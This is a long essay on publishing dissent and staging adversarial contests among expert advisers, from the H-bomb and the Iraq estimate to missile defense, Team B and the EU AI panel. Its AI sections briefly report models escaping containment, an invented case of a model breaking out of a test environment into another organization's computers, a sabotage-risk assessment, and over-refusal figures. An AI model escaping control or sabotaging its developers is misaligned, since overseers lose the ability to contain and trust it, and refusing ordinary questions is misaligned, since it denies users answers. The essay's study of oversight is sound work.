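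The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that the scientists had no business advising on strategy, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council and met its members on 31 January 1950. People who were there recalled that he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided within minutes to go ahead. In a letter kept in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) directed the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. He told the public only that the commission would "continue its work", but a secret order for an all-out effort followed in March, according to The New York Review of Books.

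Truman learned from the split report that none of the eight wanted a crash program and that they differed only over the promise. The report probably didn't change his decision. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests he had little real doubt about what he would have to do. The majority had in effect answered his question about the Russians by saying that atomic bombs would be enough even if the Russians succeeded. But that was a strategic judgment, and the Joint Chiefs had given him the opposite one.

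Comparing the opinions more closely might at least have given Truman another option. Fermi, Rabi, Dean and Strauss all wanted to approach Moscow before the country committed itself to building the Super, though the two physicists wanted a public appeal and the two commissioners wanted secret talks. The memorandum listed these proposals without noting the overlap. If someone had asked Fermi and Rabi whether they would build the Super after a Soviet refusal, Truman would have known whether four of his advisers supported the same plan.

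Historians can check signed opinions against events. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952, well within the five years the scientists had estimated, and the Soviet Union tested its own version of the design three years later. The majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would succeed within a decade, a statement too vague for any outcome to refute. Herbert York, the former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers Truman overruled had been basically correct.

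An adviser's enemies can use the same record. At a 1954 hearing on whether he was a security risk, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* recounts that the government's lawyer then read him the sentence he had signed about never producing the bomb. The lawyer also questioned him on whether the committee had really been unanimous. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. Scientists who expect such treatment will write cautious dissents or none.

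### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war with Iraq, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of the country's weapons. Most of the agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear program. An important part of their evidence was his attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for uranium centrifuges. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed. Its analysts saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear program, and thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets.

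The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) points to this view in its first paragraph but presents it at the end, after all the majority's findings. The bureau gave reasons that others could check. Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, had tested them in ways that did not suggest centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. The bureau also relied on technical experts at the Energy Department, who thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium.

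The phrase "most agencies" did not show that the agencies dissenting on centrifuges and aircraft were the ones with the most relevant expertise. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, rejected the tubes as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, although it agreed on other grounds that the program had restarted. The estimate also warned that Iraq was developing a drone, probably to spread biological weapons. The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed about the drone's purpose, because its small size suggested that it was mainly for reconnaissance.

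The bureau's most important remark, that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious", was also the hardest to find. It appeared on page 84, under a heading about aluminum tubes. President George W. Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address three months later, citing the British government. In July 2003 the White House released parts of the estimate to show that Bush had good reason to worry about Iraq's nuclear program. The release also made the dissent public, as Fox News' *White House Releases Iraq WMD Report* noted. Officials admitted at the time that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole document.

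Few legislators had read it either. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives went beyond the summary. The public version, which the CIA released a week before the vote in Congress, showed less of the disagreement. When the Carnegie Endowment compared the two texts in 2004, it found that "most agencies" had become "most analysts", so a reader could not tell that a whole bureau dissented, and that the Air Force's objection had disappeared.

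After the invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the intelligence had not supported the majority's nuclear judgment, and said it agreed with the State Department's bureau. A presidential commission reported the next year that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The bureau had also been wrong to think that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities, and it had not dissented from the mistaken finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

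A more prominent dissent would probably not have prevented the war, since the agencies agreed about those other weapons and Bush had further reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. But it might well have kept the uranium claim out of his speech, and would have given undecided legislators a specific question to ask about the tubes.

### Dissents at the National Academies

The US National Academies, which run expert studies for the government, ask their committees to seek consensus but allow a member who cannot accept the result to publish a short dissent in the report. In 1980 their committee on low-level radiation published dissents from both directions. The members had good data on cancer after high doses and had to extrapolate to low ones. The majority used a formula with two terms:

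extra risk = *a* × dose + *b* × dose².

The chairman, Edward Radford, thought the evidence favored the first term alone, and Harald Rossi favored the second. The choice matters a great deal at low doses. If a large dose causes 100 cancers in a population, a tenth of that dose causes 10 by Radford's rule and only one by Rossi's. The majority's formula gave an answer in between. Regulators could see from the dissents that this answer was a compromise between two serious positions, and how far apart those positions were.

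A 2002 study of fuel economy rules drew a narrower dissent. The majority found that making cars lighter and smaller in the 1970s and 1980s had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. David Greene and Maryanne Keller objected that the data could not support such a confident conclusion. Their appendix gave later researchers a specific objection to test. A 2012 government study that held vehicle size constant found a statistically significant increase in deaths only when the lighter cars lost weight.

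### What 29 members of the EU panel could do

The EU's scientific panel on AI makes its most important decisions by vote. Under the European Commission's regulation, an alert to the AI Office about systemic risk needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 when all 60 seats are filled. Requesting information from a company needs the support of a third, or 20. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the company for changes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The regulation has no provision for minority opinions.

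The panel could provide for minority opinions in its rules of procedure, which it has to publish. The European Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, did not include any such rules. The Commission's standard rules for expert groups are a good model. According to the European Ombudsman, they allow members who vote against an opinion or abstain to attach a summary of their reasons. But the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), where the member states sit, cited the standard rules in its own rules and left this right out.

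Without such a right, the AI Office might never hear that a large minority of the panel was worried about a catastrophe. Suppose 29 members put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent and the other 31 put it at 0.1 percent. The average estimate is 9.7 percent, but the panel cannot issue an alert if the 31 vote against it.

The 29 would have other options, all of them limited. They have more than enough votes to authorize a request for company documents, but only the member in charge of a task can submit it, and the Commission chooses that member. If the AI Office agrees, only that member and the task's two contributors may see the documents, so at least 26 of the 29 would not see them. The 29 could ask for a hearing, but the chair may refuse. They could also publish a letter, but they would have to leave out everything confidential, which might well include their best evidence.

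A minority that opposes an alert has a different problem. The regulation does not require the panel to report the vote, so the AI Office might not know whether an alert had passed by 31 to 29 or by 60 to 0. If each member independently has a probability *p* of voting correctly, a vote of *m* to *n* multiplies the odds that the majority is right by

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(*m* − *n*).

If each panel member has a 60 percent chance of being right, a 31–29 vote multiplies the odds that the majority is right by only 2.25, while a 40–20 vote multiplies them by more than 3,000. The second figure is much too high, because panel members read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, but the AI Office should still treat the two results differently.

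The panel's rules must also cover voting by silence, which could reverse a result because members who do not reply usually count as agreeing. If 25 members support an alert, 25 oppose it and 10 do not reply, the alert is six votes short. But under the rule the AI Board adopted in 2024 for written votes, the 10 would count as supporters and the alert would pass with 35 votes.

By late November 2026, the panel had not faced such a vote in public. Its members had instead contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That informal route works only while the AI Office is willing, so the panel should adopt two rules now. First, it should report the vote count with every alert and let the losing side attach its reasons. Second, if an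 alert fails with at least 20 members in favor, the panel should send their reasons to the AI Office, marked as a minority opinion.

### Is it wise to publish dissent?

Critics worry about false balance. One crank among forty members can look like half of the debate if his statement stands next to the majority's. Printing the number of members on each side doesn't fully solve this problem. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts stood on each side of various questions. When he added a comment from one expert on each side, people became worse at telling strong agreement from weak. Requiring a minimum number of signatures for a dissent would still be a mistake, because a badly outnumbered minority can be right, as the State Department's bureau was on Iraq and the Air Force was on the drones. A panel would do better to require dissenters to offer evidence that reviewers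 can check, and to let the majority answer it.

Members may also dissent to become famous, and those who plan to do so have little reason to help improve the common text. The best protection is the rule that members must object during drafting, because colleagues can then address reasonable objections and leave no disagreement to publicize. A strict word limit also helps.

A more serious worry is that leaders will pick whichever opinion they like, though they hardly need a dissent to do that. Truman went against the majority of both his scientists and his commissioners, and Bush used a claim that a named bureau had called dubious. A signed dissent makes such choices easier to examine afterward, as the Senate committee found with the tubes. But that review came after the war had started, so an official who rejects either opinion should have to write down why before acting.

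Publishing members' reasons under their names is worth these drawbacks when they disagree about a probability or a recommendation, but seldom when they disagree about tone. Names let readers check the signatories' expertise, interests and past forecasts. If members have reason to fear reprisals, such as the loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance, the panel can give the names to the official it advises and publish only the number of members who held each view.

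### A one-page form for dissenters

A form makes it harder to write a dissent that expresses only indignation. In the invented example below, a company's AI model breaks out of a test environment and gets into another organization's computers. The company responds by disconnecting its test machines from the internet. The EU panel votes 31 to 29 against an alert, and the minority fills in the form.

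| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The sentence we dispute | "The incident does not show a concrete risk to the European Union." |
| What we accept | The company's account of the incident. The company has also cut off internet access, as it says. |
| Where we differ, and what kind of question it is | A forecast. We doubt that the isolation will hold, because engineers often need to reconnect machines and newer models are better at finding gaps. |
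| Our estimate and the majority's | The chance that this company's models break into another outside system by the end of 2027. Our median is 30 percent and the majority's is 4 percent. |
| Our best evidence | The company's log shows two earlier escapes from machines it had described as isolated. |
| What would change our minds | An outside team attacks the isolation once a month for six months and never gets through. |
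| What we would do now | Issue the alert, and withdraw it if the company passes all six tests. |
| What we leave to others | Whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. |
| Who we are | Twenty-nine signatures. Two of us advised a rival company before joining the panel. |

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the legal question in the second-to-last part. AI researchers have no special authority on that question, so a dissent that addressed it would invite the complaint that the Joint Chiefs made in 1950.

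An official can check whether the proposed test would really move the signatories. Suppose they think there is a 40 percent chance that the isolation is weak, and that weak isolation would lead to a break-in three times out of four. That gives their 30 percent, if sound isolation never fails. If weak isolation would survive all six monthly attacks only one time in five, then after six clean results the chance that it is weak falls to

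(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 12 percent,

and their estimate of a break-in falls to about 9 percent. The AI Office would then have good reason to order the tests. If the signatories said that six clean results would lower their estimate only to 28 percent, it should ask them for a better test.

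## Making opposing experts answer each other

A minority that fills in such a form still argues its case without interruption, whereas in a contest it has to answer the other side's questions. Contests work best when two sides have reached different numbers and outsiders can't see why. They help much less when the sides differ over values, because there is no mistake to find.

Both sides should get the same data, including secret data, and write down every assumption behind their answers before they meet. Each side should be able to question the other and demand a written reply to any question its opponents can't answer immediately. Someone both sides accept should then rule on the technical points and leave the policy to officials. When American scientists argued about missile defense in 1969, they shared most of the data but followed almost none of these other procedures.

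### How many Minuteman missiles would survive?

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a missile defense meant mainly to protect the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. His administration feared that the SS-9, a Soviet missile big enough to carry several warheads, could destroy nearly all of them in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union had a little over 200 SS-9s. The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969) reported that John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said the Soviets could have 500 by 1975, and that possibly fewer than 100 American missiles would then survive an attack.

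Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago who supported Safeguard, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 5 percent of an undefended Minuteman force would survive. George Rathjens of MIT, who opposed Safeguard, put the figure at about a quarter, and thought that quarter was more than enough to retaliate with. The two men compared notes the day before they testified. By Wohlstetter's account, their assumptions were:

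| | Rathjens | Wohlstetter |
|---|---|---|
| SS-9 missiles | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy and reliability | Same as Wohlstetter | Same as Rathjens |
| Warheads on each missile | Four of 1 megaton | Three of 5 megatons |
| Silo hardness (resistance to blast) | Two-thirds above the official estimate | Official estimate |
| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | About 60% | Nearly 99% |
| Do the Soviets retarget spare missiles to replace failures? | No | Yes, for most failures |
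| Minuteman missiles surviving | About 25% | About 5% |

A reader can rebuild both answers with a little arithmetic. Suppose a silo has a chance *s* of surviving one working warhead. If the attacker's accuracy stays the same, the yield is *y* times as large and the silo is *h* times weaker, that chance becomes roughly

*s*^[(*y* × *h*)^(2/3)].

Rathjens's figures gave a silo a 0.4 chance (*s*) of surviving a working warhead. Wohlstetter assumed warheads five times as powerful and silos weaker by a factor of 5/3, which makes the exponent about 4.1. The chance of survival is then 0.4 to the power 4.1, or about 0.02, so a working warhead would destroy its silo about 98 percent of the time, close to Wohlstetter's figure.

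Some warheads never arrive. If *r* is the chance that a warhead arrives and works, *k* is the chance that a working one destroys the silo, and the attacker aims *m* warheads at each silo, the share of silos that survive is

(1 − *r* × *k*)^*m*.

The two men's value for *r* was secret, but 75 percent comes close to reproducing their results. Rathjens assumed the Soviets had 2,000 warheads, two for each silo, so the share surviving is (1 − 0.75 × 0.6)², or 30 percent. If *k* were two-thirds instead of 60 percent, it would be exactly a quarter. Wohlstetter assumed they had 1,500 warheads, enough to aim two at half of the silos and one at the rest. About 7 percent of the first group survive and 26 percent of the second, for an average of 16 percent, which matches Wohlstetter's figure before he allowed for retargeting.

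With retargeting, the attacker fires one warhead at each silo and replaces those he sees fail. Suppose he spots four out of five failures. After about 1,250 shots, he has sent every silo a warhead that did not visibly fail, and about 72 silos survive, most of them because of failures he missed. He fires his last 250 warheads at random silos and destroys another 13. That leaves 6 percent of the silos, close to Wohlstetter's 5 percent.

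Rathjens later wrote that retargeting was the main difference between the two analyses. Wohlstetter's supporters called this untrue, because Wohlstetter had also calculated a case in which each SS-9 carried as many one-megaton warheads as American intelligence thought possible. In that case, 7.3 percent of the silos survived without retargeting and 5 percent with it. Retargeting cut the share of silos that survived by 11 percentage points if the Soviets used a few large warheads, but by only about 2 if they used many small ones. Because the effect of retargeting depended on the other assumptions, a judge could have settled the dispute by asking both men to fill in a table showing the survival rate for every combination.

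Wohlstetter and Rathjens agreed on the number of missiles, but it mattered just as much as the assumptions they disputed. With 333 SS-9s instead of 500, Wohlstetter's attacker has about 1,000 warheads and no spares for retargeting, and 26 percent of the silos survive. This matches Rathjens's answer, even though it uses Wohlstetter's assumptions about warheads and silos. The Soviet Union stopped at about 300 SS-9s and never gave them independently aimed warheads, though a later missile had them. Debating the arithmetic could not have revealed this, because both sides had taken their forecast of the number of missiles from the Pentagon.

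Questioning would have caught simpler mistakes. Ralph Lapp, a physicist whom newspapers described as science adviser to the Senate opposition, calculated that 76 percent of the force would survive. He had assumed that the Soviets would hold back a quarter of their SS-9s and fire two warheads at each silo they attacked, leaving most silos alone. But if one warhead has a 99 percent chance of destroying a silo, a second adds almost nothing. Wohlstetter and others pointed this out in April, but by then Lapp's figure had been on front pages, and the corrections got little notice.

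### The Operations Research Society as judge

In August 1969 the Senate upheld Safeguard by 51 votes to 50. Wohlstetter belonged to the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for people who apply mathematics to military and industrial decisions. Three months after the vote, he asked the society to examine the conduct of his opponents, who were not members. It appointed a committee of six, and the opponents declined to take part.

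The committee's report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. Most readers liked its roughly ten pages of general guidelines, but many did not like the 63-page appendix on the debate. The committee largely approved of Wohlstetter's work, but found that Rathjens had misread a Pentagon chart and so overestimated the hardness of the silos. It also criticized Jerome Wiesner, who had led PSAC's early panel on missile defense, and the physicist Steven Weinberg. According to a newspaper column by Joseph Alsop, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971), the committee thought the two men had "ascribed official validity" to calculations that had none.

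Some of these criticisms were deserved. For example, Wiesner, Weinberg and Rathjens had charged the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites to the defense of Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. The criticism about the chart is harder to judge, because Rathjens and Wohlstetter had exchanged their assumptions in a private conversation and later disagreed about what they had said. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long account of the debate, replied that the misreading, if it happened, had not affected Rathjens's estimate. It would have affected the estimate if Rathjens had used the hardness from the chart to get his 60 percent. With the official hardness, the simple model above gives 21 percent survivors instead of 30.

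The society had no rules for such an inquiry when it began one. In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, Doty (1972) compared the inquiry to a trial without safeguards and noted that the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the people it criticized, heard of it only when the report arrived. The society's council voted eight to five to release the report, and two of the eight had helped to draft it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971). The federation itself opposed the ABM.

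The society's defenders had reasonable answers to some of this. Leslie Edie, its vice president, wrote in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters to the journal, that statisticians could properly criticize Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behavior whether or not he called himself a statistician. Alsop reported that the opponents had turned down an offer to nominate a member of the panel, which weakens their complaint that nobody heard them. Still, one party to the debate had picked his own professional society to judge it after it was over.

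The committee's choice of subject did more damage. Doty divided the senators' decision into three questions, which were whether Minuteman would need protection, whether Safeguard could provide it, and whether having the system would be politically worthwhile. Supporters of Safeguard had argued mostly about the first question and opponents mostly about the second. Wohlstetter asked the society to examine the first, and it did. Doty thought Safeguard would be useful only if the Soviets built close to 500 SS-9s. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a much smaller force without Safeguard, and a much larger force would overwhelm it. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had served on PSAC in 1969, added that the defense of Minuteman depended on two radars, which the Soviets could attack with other missiles.

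Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey replied to Garwin that the United States could enlarge Safeguard as the threat grew. They also pointed out that the critics made inconsistent assumptions about Soviet technology. To argue that Minuteman was safe, the critics assumed the Soviets had only the simple warheads already tested on the SS-9, but to argue that Safeguard would fail, they assumed Soviet technology was as good as America's. This is a strong point, and five minutes of questioning in 1969 could have brought it out.

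The committee also held the two sides to different standards of proof. It let Wohlstetter assume retargeting because the Soviets might be able to do it, though nobody knew that either country had such a system. When Panofsky doubted that the Soviets could strike American bombers and missiles at the same time, the committee said he had to show that no reasonable tactic would work. At the end it generalized these standards. Supporters of missile defense had to show that it was desirable under one reasonable set of future conditions, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable under every such set. Garwin objected that someone buying car insurance also needs to know the price and the chance of an accident, and that by the committee's rule almost any insurance would be worth having.

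Hardly anyone changed sides. Among the technically informed people Doty knew, all but one of the supporters of missile defense liked the report, and all the opponents criticized it. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to Nixon, congratulated the society's president on "a magnificent service". Philip Morse, the society's first president, threatened to resign. Rathjens answered that the mathematics was trivial and that the gap between 25 and 5 percent came from judgments about what the Soviets would have in six years. The mathematics was simple, but his figure for the hardness of American silos was not a judgment about the Soviets.

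The original debate was more valuable than the inquiry. A retrospective, *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, describes the debate as the first time that the technical arguments for and against such a system "were fully explored before the public".

### The science court

Doty wanted congressional committees to hire a small, balanced group of respected scientists as consultants. The consultants would help choose the witnesses, question them at the hearing, demand written answers to unresolved questions, and give the committee a written evaluation. They would have to stay out of the public argument while they served. He rejected turning hearings into trials, because members of Congress would have to master the technical details as a judge does, and they don't have the time.

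Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, thought scientists could be the judges. He proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967, and in 1976 he led a presidential task force that planned an experiment with what people had begun to call a science court. *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976) is the task force's interim report.

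Under the task force's design, a government agency would choose a disputed policy with a large technical component, and each side would appoint a case manager to argue for it. The judges would be able scientists from neighboring fields with no stake in the result. Each manager would submit a list of factual claims, and the other would accept or challenge each one. A mediator would try to settle the challenged claims by finding wording both could accept. The managers would then argue the remaining claims at a public hearing, with cross-examination. Afterward, the judges would publish their findings of fact, say how certain they were, and perhaps suggest experiments, but they would not recommend a policy.

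The organizers never held a trial run. Physics Today (1976) reported in May that they had not picked an issue or set a timetable, and were still deciding how much of the procedure should be in writing. Many scientists disliked the idea of a court that ruled on truth. Critics argued that it could not neatly separate facts from values, because whoever chooses the question has already decided what matters. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers wanted it to consider whether the line was needed as well as whether it endangered health, and the two sides never agreed on terms. A party that expects to win in the legislature or the ordinary courts also has little reason to risk losing in a science court.

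Kantrowitz's court could have handled part of the Minuteman dispute well. Its judges could have looked up the official figure for silo hardness, worked out how many missiles would survive under each set of assumptions, and identified the number of future SS-9s as a forecast. They could not have told the Senate whether to build Safeguard. The best part of his design is also the easiest to carry out and needs no court. Each side goes through the other's claims and marks the ones it accepts, which an adviser can arrange by mail.

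### Team B

In 1974 Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had for years underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens who reviewed intelligence for the White House, asked the CIA to let outsiders prepare a rival estimate. The agency's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

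Three teams of outsiders received the same secret data as the government's analysts, who became known as Team A. Two of the teams studied narrow subjects, Soviet air defenses and the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and caused little controversy. The third studied Soviet aims, and "Team B" now usually means this group. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members and advisers included the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze and several retired officers. The organizers had deliberately picked people who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

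Pipes's team accused earlier analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. In its view, they had counted weapons carefully but paid too little attention to what Soviet generals wrote about using them. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and might come close to achieving this within ten years. When the two teams met that November, Team B's eminent outsiders faced mostly junior analysts and argued more persuasively. The official estimate that followed was grimmer than those of previous years, though the people involved disagreed about how much Team B had changed it. Newspapers reported the story before the end of the year.

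Later evidence was hard on many of Team B's specific claims. It thought the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had about 235. It found no sign that they could detect submarines by any means other than sound, but suggested that they might already have deployed such a system anyway. A missing sign should have made the team less worried. If it began by giving such a system a 10 percent chance, and American intelligence had an even chance of noticing one that existed, then finding nothing should have lowered the estimate to

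(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5 percent.

The official analysts' forecasts were also too high. In 1989 the CIA reviewed those it had made from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernize their long-range nuclear forces. Team B's criticism of the analysts' methods was better supported. In interviews after the Cold War, former Soviet officers confirmed that their plans for nuclear war did not follow American theories of deterrence. But they also described political leaders who dreaded such a war, which is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion.

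Wohlstetter had been right that estimates in the 1960s were too low, but by 1976 they were too high, and the outsiders Bush had approved could only push them higher. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the team on Soviet aims represented only part of the range of expert opinion. A third team that expected the Soviets to slow down would have cost little more and given Bush some protection against the mistake both other teams were making.

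### What a contest over AI would need

Wohlstetter and Rathjens could both see the government's secret estimates. In AI, much of the equivalent information belongs to companies, and critics can't see it. In the dispute over whether AI is already speeding up AI research, the useful records include how researchers spend their time, which experiments failed, and how much computing power each advance required. An outsider who has to argue from press interviews will lose to an insider who can say the internal data look different.

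A few voluntary trials have resembled a contest in some ways. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong. People can disagree about which is worse, but the rivals had at least produced the numbers together. However, neither company saw the other's training records or unreleased models, and nobody acted as judge.

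That October Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and called the risk very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluator, read an unredacted version and published a review, agreeing with the overall conclusion but not with every argument for it. This comes closer to what a government needs, because METR saw evidence that the public could not, although Anthropic chose the question and invited METR to review the answer.

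Skeptics and believers have also agreed on tests. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will go much further, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten difficult tasks, such as writing a screenplay good enough to win an Oscar. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. By accepting those odds, Brundage showed his confidence more clearly than experts usually do when they advise officials, because his side of the bet is a good one only if he has at least a 91 percent chance of winning.

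A government could combine these features in a contest over research speed-up. It would give two teams, each with at least one former lab employee, access to the same company records in a secure room. Each team would write down its assumptions and mark which of the other team's claims it accepted. Three judges, acceptable to both teams, would ask for the answer under every combination of the disputed assumptions, then publish whatever they could without revealing trade secrets. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from companies, so it is better placed to try this than the White House, which relies more on their cooperation.

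The teams should also agree on a test before anyone runs it, such as a randomized trial of the latest AI tools. Suppose one team gives an 80 percent chance that the tools will make projects at least 1.5 times faster, and the other gives 10 percent. If they do, an official should multiply the odds that the first team is right by

0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

If they don't, the odds shift toward the second team by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Depending on the result, an official who started undecided would end up about 89 percent confident in the first team or 82 percent confident in the second. But if both teams give answers near 50 percent, the trial isn't worth running for this purpose, and they should look for another one.

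Such a contest would have to be quick. The Operations Research Society took about 18 months from deciding to hold an inquiry to accepting the report, and AI companies now replace their models several times in that period. Officials also shouldn't expect the teams to agree, since participants in the 2024 adversarial collaboration on AI risk hardly changed their views after weeks of discussion. The contest should still show officials which assumptions the disagreement depends on, and that alone may justify spending a month on it.

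### When to stop a contest

An official can often tell early on that a contest is going wrong, while there is still time to change the rules or call it off:

- Everyone on a team held the same view before seeing the data. Adding one member who expects the team to be wrong is a cheap remedy.
- The experts argue about motives. The opponents of missile defense said that the society's inquiry could look like a revival of McCarthyism, and Rathjens later accused a panel member of a personal grudge. A judge can ask which number would change if the accusation were true.
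- Neither side will name a result that would count against it. If finding a secret Soviet system would have proved Team B right, and finding nothing could not prove it wrong, there was nothing to test.
- One side has to show only that something is possible, while the other has to prove that it is impossible.
- One side wrote the question.
- Famous people are questioning junior staff who can't answer back, as at the meeting of the two teams in 1976. Written questions reduce the advantage of rank.
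- Somebody leaks a draft. From then on the teams are talking to the newspapers, and the official may as well publish both cases in full.

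## Arguing for a policy, in private and in public

Some experts go beyond informing officials and try to stop a government from making what they think is a disastrous mistake. People disagree about whether these experts are still acting as scientists. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles a scientist can take. The examples in the last column apply them to missile defense.

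| Role | What the scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings and leaves their use to others | Measures how a nuclear explosion high in the air affects radar |
| Science arbiter | Answers officials' factual questions | Estimates how many decoys a radar could tell from warheads |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one policy | Urges senators to vote against the system |
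| Honest broker | Sets out the options and their likely results | Compares building the system, waiting, and negotiating a treaty |

*Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, explains that an honest broker is as involved in the decision as an advocate but has no stake in the outcome. Pielke thinks a democracy needs all four roles. He objects to a fifth, the "stealth issue advocate", who pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he calls this the fastest way to politicize science.

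The honest broker role has attracted most of the criticism. Nobody can list every option, and a broker who leaves out "stop training larger models" has helped one side. According to naturalsciences.ch, Pielke's partial answer is that experts should do this job in groups. A reviewer in American Scientist thought the role suited a "guided democracy", in which experts clarify the choices for everyone else. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers an idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves somebody's interests. His "thoughtful partisan" admits to taking a side but tries to help opponents solve the problem. Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who believe that inaction endangers society have a moral duty to press for action.

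These objections are good, but they apply mostly to treating the roles as types of person. The same adviser can report a measurement, compare three options and recommend one of them within five minutes. The official needs to know which of these the adviser is doing at each point.

### Staying, speaking out or resigning

An adviser who argues in private can see secret data and speak to the president before he decides. But outsiders can't tell whether he listened, and officials may use the adviser's name to defend a policy she opposed. If she argues in public, Congress and other scientists can check her reasoning, but the president may stop confiding in her. An adviser who resigns no longer faces this conflict, but she usually loses her access as well.

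James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, believed that members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) served the president and should resign if they did not believe in his policies. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes Killian on the physicist Richard Garwin, who testified against a presidential project while on the committee: "I still cannot defend this act." Nixon's science adviser Lee DuBridge compared himself to a soldier.

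Garwin compared himself to a lawyer with many clients. *Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025) quotes his argument that a part-time adviser could help both Congress and the administration, so long as he did not use information from one in dealing with the other. He said Congress needed his experience too because so few people understood these programs. That need is a strong argument for advising both, but the comparison to a lawyer is weak, because a lawyer can't normally represent both sides in the same dispute, and by 1970 the president and many in Congress were on opposite sides.

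Other experts left their positions before arguing in public. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian, cut his ties with the Defense Department over the Vietnam War, which reportedly enraged President Lyndon Johnson. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

An adviser has more reason to go public when the president already ignores her, because she has less influence to lose. Suppose that testifying would raise the chance of stopping a bad decision from 5 to 15 percent but would end her access. If access gives her a 2 percent chance of improving each of ten later decisions, each as important as this one, then by testifying she gains 0.1 of a good decision on average and loses 0.2, so she should keep quiet. If the president has almost stopped listening and access gives her only a 0.5 percent chance each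 time, she loses only 0.05 and should testify.

### What the scientists told Johnson

Private advice against missile defense worked for ten years. Eisenhower declined to deploy a system after consulting the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). John Kennedy attacked that decision during the 1960 campaign, but once he was president his science advisers quickly persuaded him that the technology was inadequate. By late 1966, however, the Soviet Union was building a defense around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American one, and Congress had voted $168 million for it without a request from the administration.

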